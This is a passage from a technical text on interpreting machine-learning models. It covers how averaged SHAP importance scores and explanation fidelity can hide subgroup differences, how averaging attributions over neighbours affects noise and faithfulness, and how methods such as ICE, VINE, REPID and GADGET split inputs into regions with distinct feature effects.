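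Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every chart, and trusted those more. Five looked for disagreements between the charts and tried to explain them. One of these had listed capital gain as influential after seeing the usual chart, but concluded that outliers had pulled up its mean when it ranked lower by how often it was in the top three. Another used the frequency ranking to choose diastolic blood pressure for a closer look and found patients with readings below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. The participants did not agree on which ranking suited which task, and mostly followed the short descriptions in the notebook.

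Most participants had described the model in terms of a few features at the top of the usual chart. The extra charts gave them four rankings that all looked legitimate, and they began to doubt their descriptions. One participant said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Another explained that a feature's importance now looked like a distribution instead of a single number.

Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they considered the original confidence excessive. The plots in the first notebook already showed how the scores varied, but they had not prevented the overconfidence. The new charts condensed the same information into a form that participants found easier to read.

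The most common complaint was about time. One participant said that developers in industry are often too "strapped for time" to explore additional charts, but admitted that they ought to be more careful. Okeson and colleagues suggest that the charts might seem less burdensome with practice, since the participants were all seeing them for the first time.

The study gives useful examples of how developers might use several rankings, but seven people are too few to estimate how common each response is. All seven were experienced users who had already discussed the subject with the same team. Everyone saw the single chart first, so some of the added doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. The study measured how participants' reasoning and confidence changed, but not whether their answers became more accurate. It also used only two models with modest numbers of features, and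 comparing four rankings of thousands of features would be much harder.

### How average fidelity hides a badly explained group

Averages can also mislead when used to measure the quality of explanations. Suppose the bank leaves bankruptcy out of its explanations and rebuilds each credit score from the average score and home ownership alone. The rebuilt score is off by 19.8 points for applicants who have been bankrupt and by 0.2 points for everyone else. The average error is only 0.396 points, the length of the omitted bar, even though the explanation is useless for the bankrupt applicants, who have the most at stake.

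Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences between demographic groups. They treated each explanation as a simple model $E$ that tries to reproduce the output of the original model $f$, and computed its fidelity separately for each group $g$ with $n_g$ members:

$$F_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(f(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

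Here $L$ compares the two outputs. If $L$ measures agreement, the maximum gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group. The mean gap between groups is the average absolute difference in $F_g$ over all pairs of groups. Subhash and colleagues, who use "homogeneity" to mean equal quality across groups, call $F_g$ a loss. If $L$ is a loss, higher values are worse, so the subtraction in the maximum gap has to be reversed. Otherwise, it will pick out the best-served group.

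Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on neural networks and logistic regressions, using data on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For LIME, the maximum gap in accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, with the students divided into five racial groups. Overall fidelity was above 85% for every model, so the average gave little sign of these gaps.

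The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. For LIME on the income network, the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points, but the maximum gap from average was 6.9. With two groups, the maximum gap from average equals the gap between them multiplied by the share of the data in the group with better explanations. That share was therefore about a third, and the sex with worse explanations made up about two-thirds of the data.

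SHAP's gaps were zero when it used every feature because its scores add up to the prediction. Zero gaps therefore do not show that SHAP divided the credit correctly for any group. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer features, as people often do to make explanations easier to read.

Uneven fidelity can also distort an audit for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the gap between two groups' average predictions by an amount equal to the difference between its average errors for the two groups. For example, if a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, an explanation that is right on average for men but overstates women's approvals by 10 percentage points would make the model appear to approve both groups at the same rate.

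Retraining the explanations sometimes helped. Giving more weight to the cases that LIME's simple models got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups in the training data for a decision-tree explanation did not reliably help. Subhash and colleagues warn that making fidelity more equal can lower it overall, although neither kind of retraining changed overall fidelity much in these experiments.

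### Cohort charts in SHAP software

The SHAP package can also split a dataset into groups, which it calls cohorts, and draw a separate bar for each cohort under every feature. Users can define the cohorts themselves, for example by labelling each person as a man or a woman, or by splitting a numerical feature at a chosen value. They can also choose how many cohorts they want and let a decision tree find groups with different scores. With two cohorts on the census data, the tree separates people with high capital gains from those with low ones.

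The software does not recompute the scores for each cohort, so the overall bar is the average of the cohort bars, weighted by cohort size. Splitting the bank's applicants by bankruptcy would replace the single bankruptcy bar of 0.396 with bars of 19.8 and 0.2. Splitting them by home ownership would reveal nothing about bankruptcy, because its bar would be 0.396 in both cohorts.

Automatic cohorts need checking. In one SHAP reference example, the scores are random numbers unrelated to the features, but SHAP still splits the inputs into three cohorts of 182, 12 and 306 when requested. So the existence of cohorts isn't evidence that the model treats them differently, and a bar based on 12 inputs may be mostly noise. SHAP's *Release notes* list an error added in version 0.47.0, from March 2025, for attempts to split explanations of models with several outputs.

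Cohort bars usually show mean absolute scores, which hide direction. To show direction, SHAP's *API Reference* lists a chart of the difference between two groups' mean signed scores. These means can be informative even when the signed mean over the whole dataset is zero. If home ownership is more common among older applicants, for example, its mean score will be positive for them and negative for younger ones. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* explains that the differences for all the features add up to the gap between the two groups' average predictions. The package also has functions for the maximum, minimum and percentiles of the scores, so users can calculate the range and typical range for each cohort.

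## Averaging an input's attribution with those of its neighbours

A SHAP importance chart describes a model by averaging attributions over a whole dataset. Averaging can also help explain a single input. For example, a bank that has to explain one rejection could average the applicant's attribution with those of similar applicants, hoping the average describes the applicant better than their own attribution does.

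Averaging can work because attributions are often noisy. LIME and most general-purpose versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run on the same input gives different scores. A deep network's gradient involves no random sampling, but it can change completely between two images that look identical. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) argues that people may distrust explanations that change when the input barely does, and that attackers can manipulate such explanations more easily. If similar inputs should have similar explanations, averaging those explanations might remove the noise and keep what they share.

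### When the average is closer

For one feature and a group of $n$ inputs, let $a_i$ be member $i$'s true score, which is the score the method would give with unlimited samples. Suppose the true scores have variance $t^2$ within the group. The computed score is $a_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ and is independent across members. A member's own computed score therefore has an expected squared error of $s^2$.

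The error of the group mean has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (a_j + \varepsilon_j) - a_i \;=\; (\bar a - a_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \varepsilon_j$$

The first part is the difference between the member and its group. Its expected square is $t^2(1-1/n)$, the within-group variance from the loss identity. The second part is the average noise, with an expected square of $s^2/n$. The expected squared error of the group mean is therefore

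$$t^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Subtracting this from $s^2$ leaves $(1-1/n)(s^2-t^2)$. Whatever the size of the group, the mean is closer to the true score when $t^2$ is below $s^2$ and further from it when $t^2$ is above $s^2$. A larger group increases the gain or the loss.

Suppose a bank computes a score for income for each of ten applicants, and each score has a noise variance of 4. The table shows the expected squared errors for a group with similar true scores and one with varied true scores.

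| Group | Own score | Group mean | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ($t^2 = 1$) | 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Varied ($t^2 = 9$) | 4 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The last column gives the group mean a weight of $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ and the applicant's own score the remaining weight. This mix beats both alternatives, but it requires estimates of the two variances, which we can get by running the method twice on each input. Half the mean squared difference between runs estimates $s^2$, and the variance of single-run scores across the group estimates $s^2+t^2$.

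These errors are averages over the group, so the mean can still be less accurate than an unusual member's own score. In the similar group, for an applicant whose true score is 2.5 away from the group's average, the expected squared error is 6.65 using the mean and 4 using their own score.

The gain also depends on the noise being independent. If the bank uses one small background sample for everybody, all ten scores share the resulting error and averaging doesn't remove it. If the noise comes from random sampling, running the method for longer on the one applicant reduces $s^2$ without adding error from the neighbours. Averaging therefore makes most sense when the neighbours' attributions already exist.

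### Borrowing from training examples

Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, proposed a method called AVA, short for Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents. They compare it to a doctor who diagnoses a patient by recalling similar past patients and which measurements mattered for them. AVA explains a test input in three steps:

1. It estimates how much the model's loss on the test input would change if each training example counted slightly more in training. This is the example's influence, $\rho_j$.
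2. It selects the $k$ most influential examples and computes an attribution $a_j$ for each with SHAP or integrated gradients.
3. It averages these attributions, with weights proportional to influence:

$$\text{AVA}(x) = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j\, a_j}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Choosing examples by influence avoids having to define a distance between inputs, but influential examples are not necessarily similar to the test input. The average also leaves out the test input's own attribution, so the condition for averaging to help is stricter. With ten equally weighted examples, $t^2$ has to be below about $0.82\,s^2$.

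Bhatt and colleagues tested AVA with $k = 10$ on five tabular datasets and four models: two small neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained a separate decision tree on a limited number of features, treated those features as the right answer and measured what share of them each attribution recovered. AVA recovered more than the plain attribution in 36 of 40 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, averaging SHAP scores raised the share from 70% to 99% on Titanic passenger data but lowered it from 95% to 85% on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

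This measure, which the paper calls faithfulness, shows how well an attribution agrees with the tree rather than with the model that AVA explains. A neural network can predict well from features that the tree never uses. The test may also favour averaging, because averaging moves an attribution towards the general pattern in the data, which makes it more likely to match a tree that summarizes that pattern.

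In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) used distance instead of influence. Their aggregate Shapley value averages the SHAP scores of the $k$ training examples nearest to the test input, with weights inversely proportional to distance. They prove that the result is a set of Shapley values, since a weighted sum of Shapley values is the Shapley value of the weighted sum of the underlying games. But those games concern the neighbours' predictions, so the scores add up to the average of the neighbours' totals, which can differ from the test input's total.

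They define two measures that matter here. The average sensitivity of an explanation $g$ at an input $x$ is the mean distance between $g(x)$ and $g(z)$ over all inputs $z$ that lie within a radius $r$ of $x$ and get the same prediction. The maximum sensitivity is the largest such distance. Faithfulness is a correlation over random sets $S$ of features, all of the same size:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} g(x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

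It is high if the scores of the features in $S$ predict how much the output falls when those features return to the baseline. It measures a form of fidelity to the model, while sensitivity uses the model only to choose which inputs to compare.

The experiments used neural networks trained on Adult, Iris and MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records with 17 features for predicting sepsis.

| Measure | Explanation | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
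|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | SHAP | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| | Aggregate | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Maximum sensitivity | SHAP | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| | Aggregate | 0.52 | 1.18 | 0.72 |

Averaging lowered sensitivity in every case, though it lowered the maximum sensitivity on Iris only slightly. Some reduction is expected because nearby inputs share many neighbours, so their averages share many terms. An explanation that gave every input the same scores would have a sensitivity of zero.

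Bhatt and colleagues report faithfulness only for single methods, not for the aggregate. With a baseline of zero and sets of two features, SHAP scored 0.62 on Adult and 0.67 on Iris. On MIMIC, with sets of ten, it scored 0.31. Their results therefore show that averaging makes SHAP steadier, but not whether it brings the attributions closer to the model's behaviour.

### Averaging over altered copies of one input

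Yeh and colleagues did test averages against the model. They used SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of many slightly altered copies of one input. Their measure, infidelity, changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores $\Phi$ predict:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

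On images of handwritten digits, averaging gradients over 200 copies cut the maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and the infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For integrated gradients, infidelity fell from 2.75 to 1.52. Improvements on colour photographs were often much smaller.

The paper uses an artificial function to show how an average gradient can be more faithful than an exact one. The function's gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow strips. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second feature has no effect. But raising that feature by 4 raises the output by 2. The average gradient over a wide area, about (0.5, 0.5), predicts this correctly. The exact gradient is right only for very small changes, so whether its variation counts as noise depends on how large a change the explanation should cover.

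Lower infidelity did not necessarily help people. In another experiment, 16 participants used explanations to judge whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. Averaging the gradients reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. An explanation designed to minimize infidelity led to 88% correct answers.

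How many copies an average needs depends on the attribution method. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied this for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through a network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. If a score always lies in a range of width $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average over $m$ independent copies differs from its expected value by at most

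$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Halving this bound requires four times as many copies for any method, but $R$ differs between methods. For gradients, the bound on $R$ grows with the size of the network's weights. For a version of LRP that ignores negative contributions, $R$ is 1 regardless of the weights. For another version that includes negative contributions, the bound on $R$ doesn't depend on the weights either, but it grows so fast with depth that it exceeds 780,000 for ten layers.

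The guarantee is weak even with $R = 1$. It takes 185 copies to get one score within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability, but the scores of all the pixels add up to at most 1, so a typical pixel's score is far smaller than 0.1.

Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on 1,000 photographs with three networks. They compared the average attributions from two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each photograph. The distance between the two averages was typically at least 50 times larger for gradient methods than for LRP, but much of this difference came from the different scales of the scores. After they rescaled each average to the same length, the distances for gradient methods were still two to nine times larger than for the version of LRP that ignores negative contributions. A third version of LRP did worse than gradients on one of the networks, a transformer.

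These averages converge to the expected attribution over all altered copies, not to the attribution of the original photograph. Adding copies reduces the $s^2/n$ term in the earlier formula but does not remove the error due to $t^2$. The same bound applies to a random sample from a group of distinct inputs. It limits the error in the group mean, but any one member's attribution can still be far from that mean.

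### Where the model changes sharply

A stable explanation can be wrong if the model is unstable. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ passes zero. If the background data for both features come from independent standard normal distributions, the SHAP scores are (−3.75, −0.75) just below the jump and (3.75, 3.75) just above it. These scores contain no noise, so averaging them can only make the explanation worse. Their mean is (0, 1.5), which gives $x_1$ a score of zero even though it causes the whole jump.

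The aggregate Shapley value is vulnerable to this because it selects neighbours by distance alone, even though the accompanying definition of sensitivity compares only inputs with the same prediction. Applying that condition to the neighbours would prevent averaging across the jump. It would not help where inputs have the same prediction for different reasons, as with the large flats and the new flats that all rent for 1,200 euros.

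The size of the neighbourhood can be adjusted. Smoothed SHAP, introduced by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, averages the SHAP scores of surrounding inputs $x'$ with weights such as $\exp(-\|x'-x\|^2/\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the neighbourhood's size. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the result approaches the input's own attribution. When $\sigma$ is very large, the result is close to the average over the whole dataset.

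The bandwidth can also differ between features. For example, a model that predicts fitness might use a person's weight and age. Weight varies during the day and scales are imprecise, so averaging over nearby weights is reasonable. Age doesn't vary in this way, so its bandwidth can stay near zero.

Choosing a good neighbourhood size requires testing fidelity to the model, because the largest neighbourhood would score best on sensitivity alone. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. Some smoothing was therefore better than none, but too much made the explanations less faithful. A radius that works well on average may still be too wide for an input next to a jump.

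Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which needs no new SHAP computations once the neighbours' scores are known. For one 42-year-old in the Adult data, SHAP gave age a positive score and education a negative one, but both signs reversed when the bandwidth exceeded 1. The plot shows that this person's attribution differs from those of similar people, but not whether the difference is noise or a real peculiarity of the model at that point.

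They also tested averages over real neighbours on handwritten digits, using the scores to choose which pixels to erase from images of an 8 to push the model's prediction towards a 3. Erasing pixels chosen with the averaged scores changed the model's output less than erasing those chosen with the original scores. They attribute this to information lost in averaging. Yeh and colleagues found the opposite when averaging over altered copies of a single image, perhaps because the pen strokes stay in the same place across copies but vary between different people's digits.

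Neighbourhood SHAP, proposed by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, makes an explanation more local by averaging over nearby inputs in the background data instead of averaging attributions. In the model with the jump, it gives $x_1$ a large score near zero and a smaller one further away, whereas ordinary SHAP gives it a score of the same size everywhere. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, temperature had a positive score on one hot day when that day was compared with all days, but a negative score when it was compared with similar days. Warm weather generally increases rentals but very hot weather reduces them, and averaging ordinary SHAP scores over several hot days could easily miss that reversal.

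## Effect curves averaged within regions of the input space

Unlike a single score for temperature, a curve can show that warmth increases bicycle rentals up to a point and then reduces them. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one curve for every input, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. To draw it, they vary one feature over a series of values, hold the input's other features fixed and record the model's prediction at each value.

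The partial dependence curve is the mean of all the ICE curves. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, and it remains one of the most common ways to summarize how predictions depend on a feature. It is a form of explain-then-average that averages curves instead of scores.

### A flat average of steep curves

Suppose a model predicts the daily sales of four food stalls from the temperature and the type of stall. Two stalls sell ice cream and two sell soup.

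| Stall | 5°C | 15°C | 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ice cream | 260 | 300 | 340 |
| Small, ice cream | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Large, soup | 340 | 300 | 260 |
| Small, soup | 140 | 100 | 60 |
| Mean (partial dependence) | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The partial dependence curve is flat, as it would be if the model didn't use temperature. But going from 5 to 25 degrees changes every stall's prediction by 80.

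Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect with simulated data. The outcome rose by 5 for each unit of the first feature when a second feature was positive, and fell by 5 otherwise. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 1,000 samples. The partial dependence curve for the first feature suggested no meaningful relationship, while the ICE curves formed one rising group and one falling group.

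They also examined a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat. For individual patients, however, the model predicted that receiving the drug instead of therapy would change the depression score by between −3 and +3 points, which is almost 20% of the range observed in the trial. It generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

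Such a pattern could be an accident of the fitted model. To check, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial datasets in which the effect of treatment did not depend on the other features, and trained the same kind of model on each. They then hid the real plot among the plots from these 19 models. The real plot was easy to pick out, and a random guess would find it only one time in 20.

ICE curves show that a feature's effect differs between inputs, but not which other feature is responsible. With thousands of inputs, the curves also overlap. Several later methods therefore sort the curves into groups and draw one mean curve for each group.

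### VINE: clustering the curves

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, sorts the curves for each feature in three steps:

1. VINE clusters the ICE curves by their slopes. Britton first tried clustering by height, but this grouped curves that a person would clearly separate.
2. It looks for a rule that describes each cluster, such as "not a working day". To find one, it fits a decision tree with a single split that separates the cluster's members from all other inputs.
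3. It merges clusters with nearly the same rule, meaning the same feature, the same direction and thresholds no more than 5% of the feature's range apart.

On hourly bicycle rental data, the partial dependence curve for the hour of the day peaked at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE showed that these peaks were much weaker on weekends and holidays.

Britton tested VINE on this dataset and two others, on diabetes and Boston house prices. The number of regions varied by feature, and Britton did not report how much the clusters reduced the variation between curves. The main test measured fidelity to the model by rebuilding each prediction as the average prediction plus the value from one curve for each feature. VINE's curves reproduced the model's predictions better than partial dependence curves on all three datasets, and better than the inputs' own ICE curves on two.

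The second result is surprising, since an input's own curve should describe it best. Britton suggests that averaging removes instabilities in the individual curves. Another likely reason is that summing an input's curves can count an interaction more than once. If a model multiplies three features that each average zero, each of the input's three ICE curves contains the whole product, so their sum includes it three times. The result therefore doesn't show that a cluster's mean curve describes an input better than the input's own curve.

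### REPID: splitting the inputs

VINE finds its rules after forming the clusters, so a rule may fit its cluster poorly or overlap with another rule. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) also criticizes VINE for making the user choose the number of clusters. In one of the paper's simulations, VINE separated the curves well with two clusters, but when it started with five and merged them into three, two of those three still mixed curves of different shapes.

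REPID starts from the rules. It tries every split of the inputs on every other feature and keeps the one that makes the curves on each side most alike. Before comparing the curves, it centres each one by subtracting the curve's own mean. Write $c_i(v_k)$ for the centred curve of input $i$ at the $k$-th of $m$ values of the feature, and $\bar c_N$ for the mean of these curves in a region $N$. The variation within the region is

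$$R(N) = \sum_{i \in N}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(c_i(v_k) - \bar c_N(v_k)\big)^2$$

REPID chooses the split that minimizes $R(N_{\text{left}}) + R(N_{\text{right}})$, and then splits each side again in the same way.

If we treat the $m$ values of an input's centred curve as its attribution, $R(N)$ is the region's within-group variance multiplied by the number of inputs in it, so splitting the region can never increase the total.

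The food stalls show why centring matters. The table gives the total variation at the three temperatures.

| Split | Raw curves | Centred curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132,800 | 12,800 |
| Large and small stalls | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Ice cream and soup | 120,000 | 0 |

With raw curves, the best split is by size, because large stalls sell more at every temperature, but both halves still have a flat mean. Centring removes the differences in level, and the best split is then between ice cream and soup. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the variation between centred curves depends only on interactions, meaning how the feature's effect changes with the other features.

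In the main simulation used to test REPID, the slope of one feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. REPID found the four regions with three splits, using a random forest trained on 500 samples. The first split removed 83.5% of the variation, and the other two together removed another 14%.

They also applied REPID to a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic from data on 891 passengers. The partial dependence curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. With at most three levels of splits, and so at most eight regions, REPID removed 64% of the variation, mostly by splitting on sex, passenger class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply from birth until the age of 20 to 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, the predicted chance was high at every age.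 The remaining 36% of the variation lies within the regions, so these curves still do not describe every passenger well.

### GADGET: several features and other effect measures

REPID produces different regions for each feature, which makes it hard to describe a group of inputs as a whole. GADGET, from Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, finds one set of regions for a whole set $S$ of features. It adds up the variation for all of them and chooses the split that minimizes

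$$\sum_{j \in S}\big(R_j(N_{\text{left}}) + R_j(N_{\text{right}})\big)$$

GADGET can also use two other kinds of effect in place of ICE curves. One comes from accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each input in an interval, ALE measures how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from one interval to the next. The other is the SHAP score, which GADGET compares with a smooth curve fitted to the scores in each region.

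Before applying GADGET to real data, Herbinger and colleagues tested it on a simulation in which one feature's effect had a slope of 3 or −3, depending on the sign of another feature, so its average effect curve was flat. A single split, at −0.003 instead of the correct 0, removed 98.6% of the variation in the first feature's curves.

| Data | Effects | Features in $S$ | Regions | Variation removed |
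|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | ICE | 5 | 4 | 86% |
| Bicycle rentals | ALE | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Spam emails | ICE | 12 | 5 | 67% |

The first model predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, would rate a defendant as high-risk. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET split the 3,373 defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and sex were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. An audit based on the overall curves could have missed these larger differences. Because the model only imitates COMPAS scores, the result does not show how COMPAS itself works.

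For bicycle rentals, GADGET split working days from other days, as VINE had done with a different type of model. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days again, and the variation in the hour's effect fell by a further 15%. The effect of temperature hardly varied between the regions. A feature can therefore help define regions even if its own curves are nearly parallel.

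These percentages measure fidelity to members on the same inputs that determined the splits, so they may be lower for new inputs. Because they are relative, removing 86% of a large variation can leave more variation than removing 67% of a small one.

SHAP scores depend on background data, so they can change when recomputed within a region. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET usually found all five if it recomputed the scores after every split, but typically stopped at two if it kept the original scores. SHAP divides an interaction among all the features involved, so each feature's share of a complex interaction is too small to prompt a split. Recomputing the scores within a region simplifies the interaction but takes much longer.

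In 2025, Meng and colleagues made the related criticism that scores computed before grouping contain information from outside the group. This criticism applies less to ICE curves, because each curve depends only on the model and the features held fixed for one input.

### Forward marginal effects

A curve for every feature in every region can be more than a reader needs. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, use one number per input instead. The forward marginal effect is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ increases by a chosen step $h$ and the other features, $x_{-j}$, stay the same:

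$$f(x_j + h,\; x_{-j}) - f(x_j,\; x_{-j})$$

They prefer this to the derivative, the usual marginal effect in statistics. For a model that squares its input, the derivative at 1 is 2, but going from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3. Derivatives are even less useful for decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps, because the derivative is zero almost everywhere. With a large enough step, the difference in predictions includes a jump.

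Each forward marginal effect is the difference in height between two points on an input's ICE curve, the first of which is at the input's actual feature value. The average of these effects generally differs from the change along the partial dependence curve, where every input starts from the same feature value.

Scholbeck and colleagues reject a single average effect as a summary of a nonlinear model, arguing that it represents few inputs when effects vary and that opposite effects can cancel out. This is a sound objection to using the average to describe the model, but the average still gives the correct total. For the four food stalls, the average effect is zero, and one more degree does leave their combined predicted sales unchanged.

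Their alternative is the conditional average marginal effect, which is the mean effect within a region where the effects are similar. A decision tree finds the regions by predicting the effects from the features. On the Boston housing data, they measured how one more room per home changed the predicted median house value. The effect averaged $5,430 across all districts, with a standard deviation of 68% of that average. The tree produced four regions, including one of 113 districts where the effect averaged $6,790, with a standard deviation of 31% of that average. The variance in this region was about a third of the variance across all districts.

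A single difference also does not show the shape of the curve between its two ends. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure of how closely the prediction follows a straight line over the step. It is 1 for a straight path and negative if a constant would fit better. It averaged 0.93 in the region of 113 districts, so half a room would usually have about half the effect there. The R package *fmeffects* (2023) calculates the effects, this measure and the conditional averages.

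### How many regions, and how stable

All these methods work best when effects switch abruptly between a few values, as they do in most of the simulations, but many interactions are gradual. If a model multiplies two features, the slope of the first feature's curve equals the value of the second. When the second feature's values are evenly spread, dividing its range into $k$ equal regions leaves $1/k^2$ of the variation in slope. Two regions remove 75%, four remove 94% and ten remove 99%. If the slope depends on three such features and each range must be divided into four, there are 64 regions, too many for most readers.

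Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the variation, provided GADGET can split on every feature involved. In practice, they stop when a split removes less than a set fraction, usually 15% to 25%, of the variation the previous split removed. Even so, the spam model has 60 curves to read, one for each of 12 features in five regions, and a third of the variation remains. They had already cut the features from 57 to 12, partly with a test that retrains the model on shuffled outcomes to see how much the curves vary by chance.

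The boundaries can also be unstable, because a small change in the data can alter a tree's first split and every split below it. Herbinger and colleagues respond that REPID gave stable results when they repeated their simulations 30 times, but those results concern how strongly features interact, and the boundaries could still move. Scholbeck and colleagues reply that different trees can define the same regions, so only the regions need to be stable. They use a type of tree that splits only where a statistical test finds a significant difference. Before treating "defendants over 32" as a meaningful group, an analyst could repeat the split on random resamples of the data and see how far the boundary moves.

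A different model can also produce different regions, even if it predicts equally well. The regions describe one fitted model and are not necessarily natural divisions in the population.

### Predictions for impossible inputs

ICE curves change one feature and hold the others fixed, which can create impossible inputs. An early version of VINE found that predicted rentals were unusually low when the season was spring and the month was between July and December. The model had no data on such days because they don't exist, so its predictions for them were arbitrary.

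Regions based on such predictions can be wrong. Herbinger and colleagues proved that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not influence REPID's splits. But the proof takes the model's predictions as given, and a model can behave erratically where it has no data. When they later tested GADGET on neural networks with two features with a correlation of 0.9, the version based on ICE curves chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30% of runs. The SHAP version did so in 3%, and the ALE version never did. At correlations up to 0.7, all three always chose the right feature.

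ALE avoids most impossible inputs because it moves each input only to the ends of a short interval around its actual value. But it tends to split the input space into too many regions. In the simulation with five true regions, it typically produced seven or nine, depending on the model.

Forward marginal effects carry the same risk if the step is large. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend a shorter step for any input that the full step would move outside the range of the data.

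Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each input's actual value with a dot on its ICE curve. In their model of wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased. The rising part of these curves had no dots, so the model was extrapolating there, probably from the wines with more alcohol.

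## Clusters of attribution vectors: GAM and MAME

REPID and GADGET describe every group with a rule about the features, such as "working day". An analyst can also form groups without such a rule, by computing an attribution for every input and clustering inputs with similar attributions, even if the inputs have little else in common.

### Features or attributions

Suppose an insurer's model prices cover for a trip at 60 euros, plus 40 if the traveller is over 65. Three customers are 20, 60 and 66 years old. Against a 40-year-old baseline, their attributions for age are 0, 0 and 40. Sorting the customers into two groups by age puts the 60-year-old with the 66-year-old, while sorting them by attribution puts the 60-year-old with the 20-year-old.

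| Grouping | Groups | Mean score for age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By age | 20; 60 and 66 | 0; 20 | 267 |
| By attribution | 20 and 60; 66 | 0; 40 | 0 |

Grouping by age joins two customers who are six years apart but pay different prices, while grouping by attribution joins two who pay the same price but are 40 years apart. Grouping by attribution will always do well on this measure, because k-means on attributions searches for the groups with the lowest squared error.

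The model can respond differently to the same change in two inputs that share an attribution. Six more years would cost the 60-year-old 40 euros and the 20-year-old nothing. The group's score of 0 matches both members' scores exactly, but it doesn't show how the model's output would change as they age.

Assigning new inputs to clusters is also difficult. Amoukou and Brunel cluster importance scores and point out that members of a cluster need not be close in the input space. But they assign new inputs to clusters by distance in the input space, which avoids computing new scores. A 64-year-old traveller is closest to the 66-year-old, so the explanation would include a surcharge that the model does not apply to the 64-year-old.

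Clustering attributions also has a practical advantage, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes under the name "supervised clustering". All the scores are in the units of the model's output, so nobody has to decide how many years of age equal 1,000 euros of income. A feature's variation affects the groups only if it affects the output.

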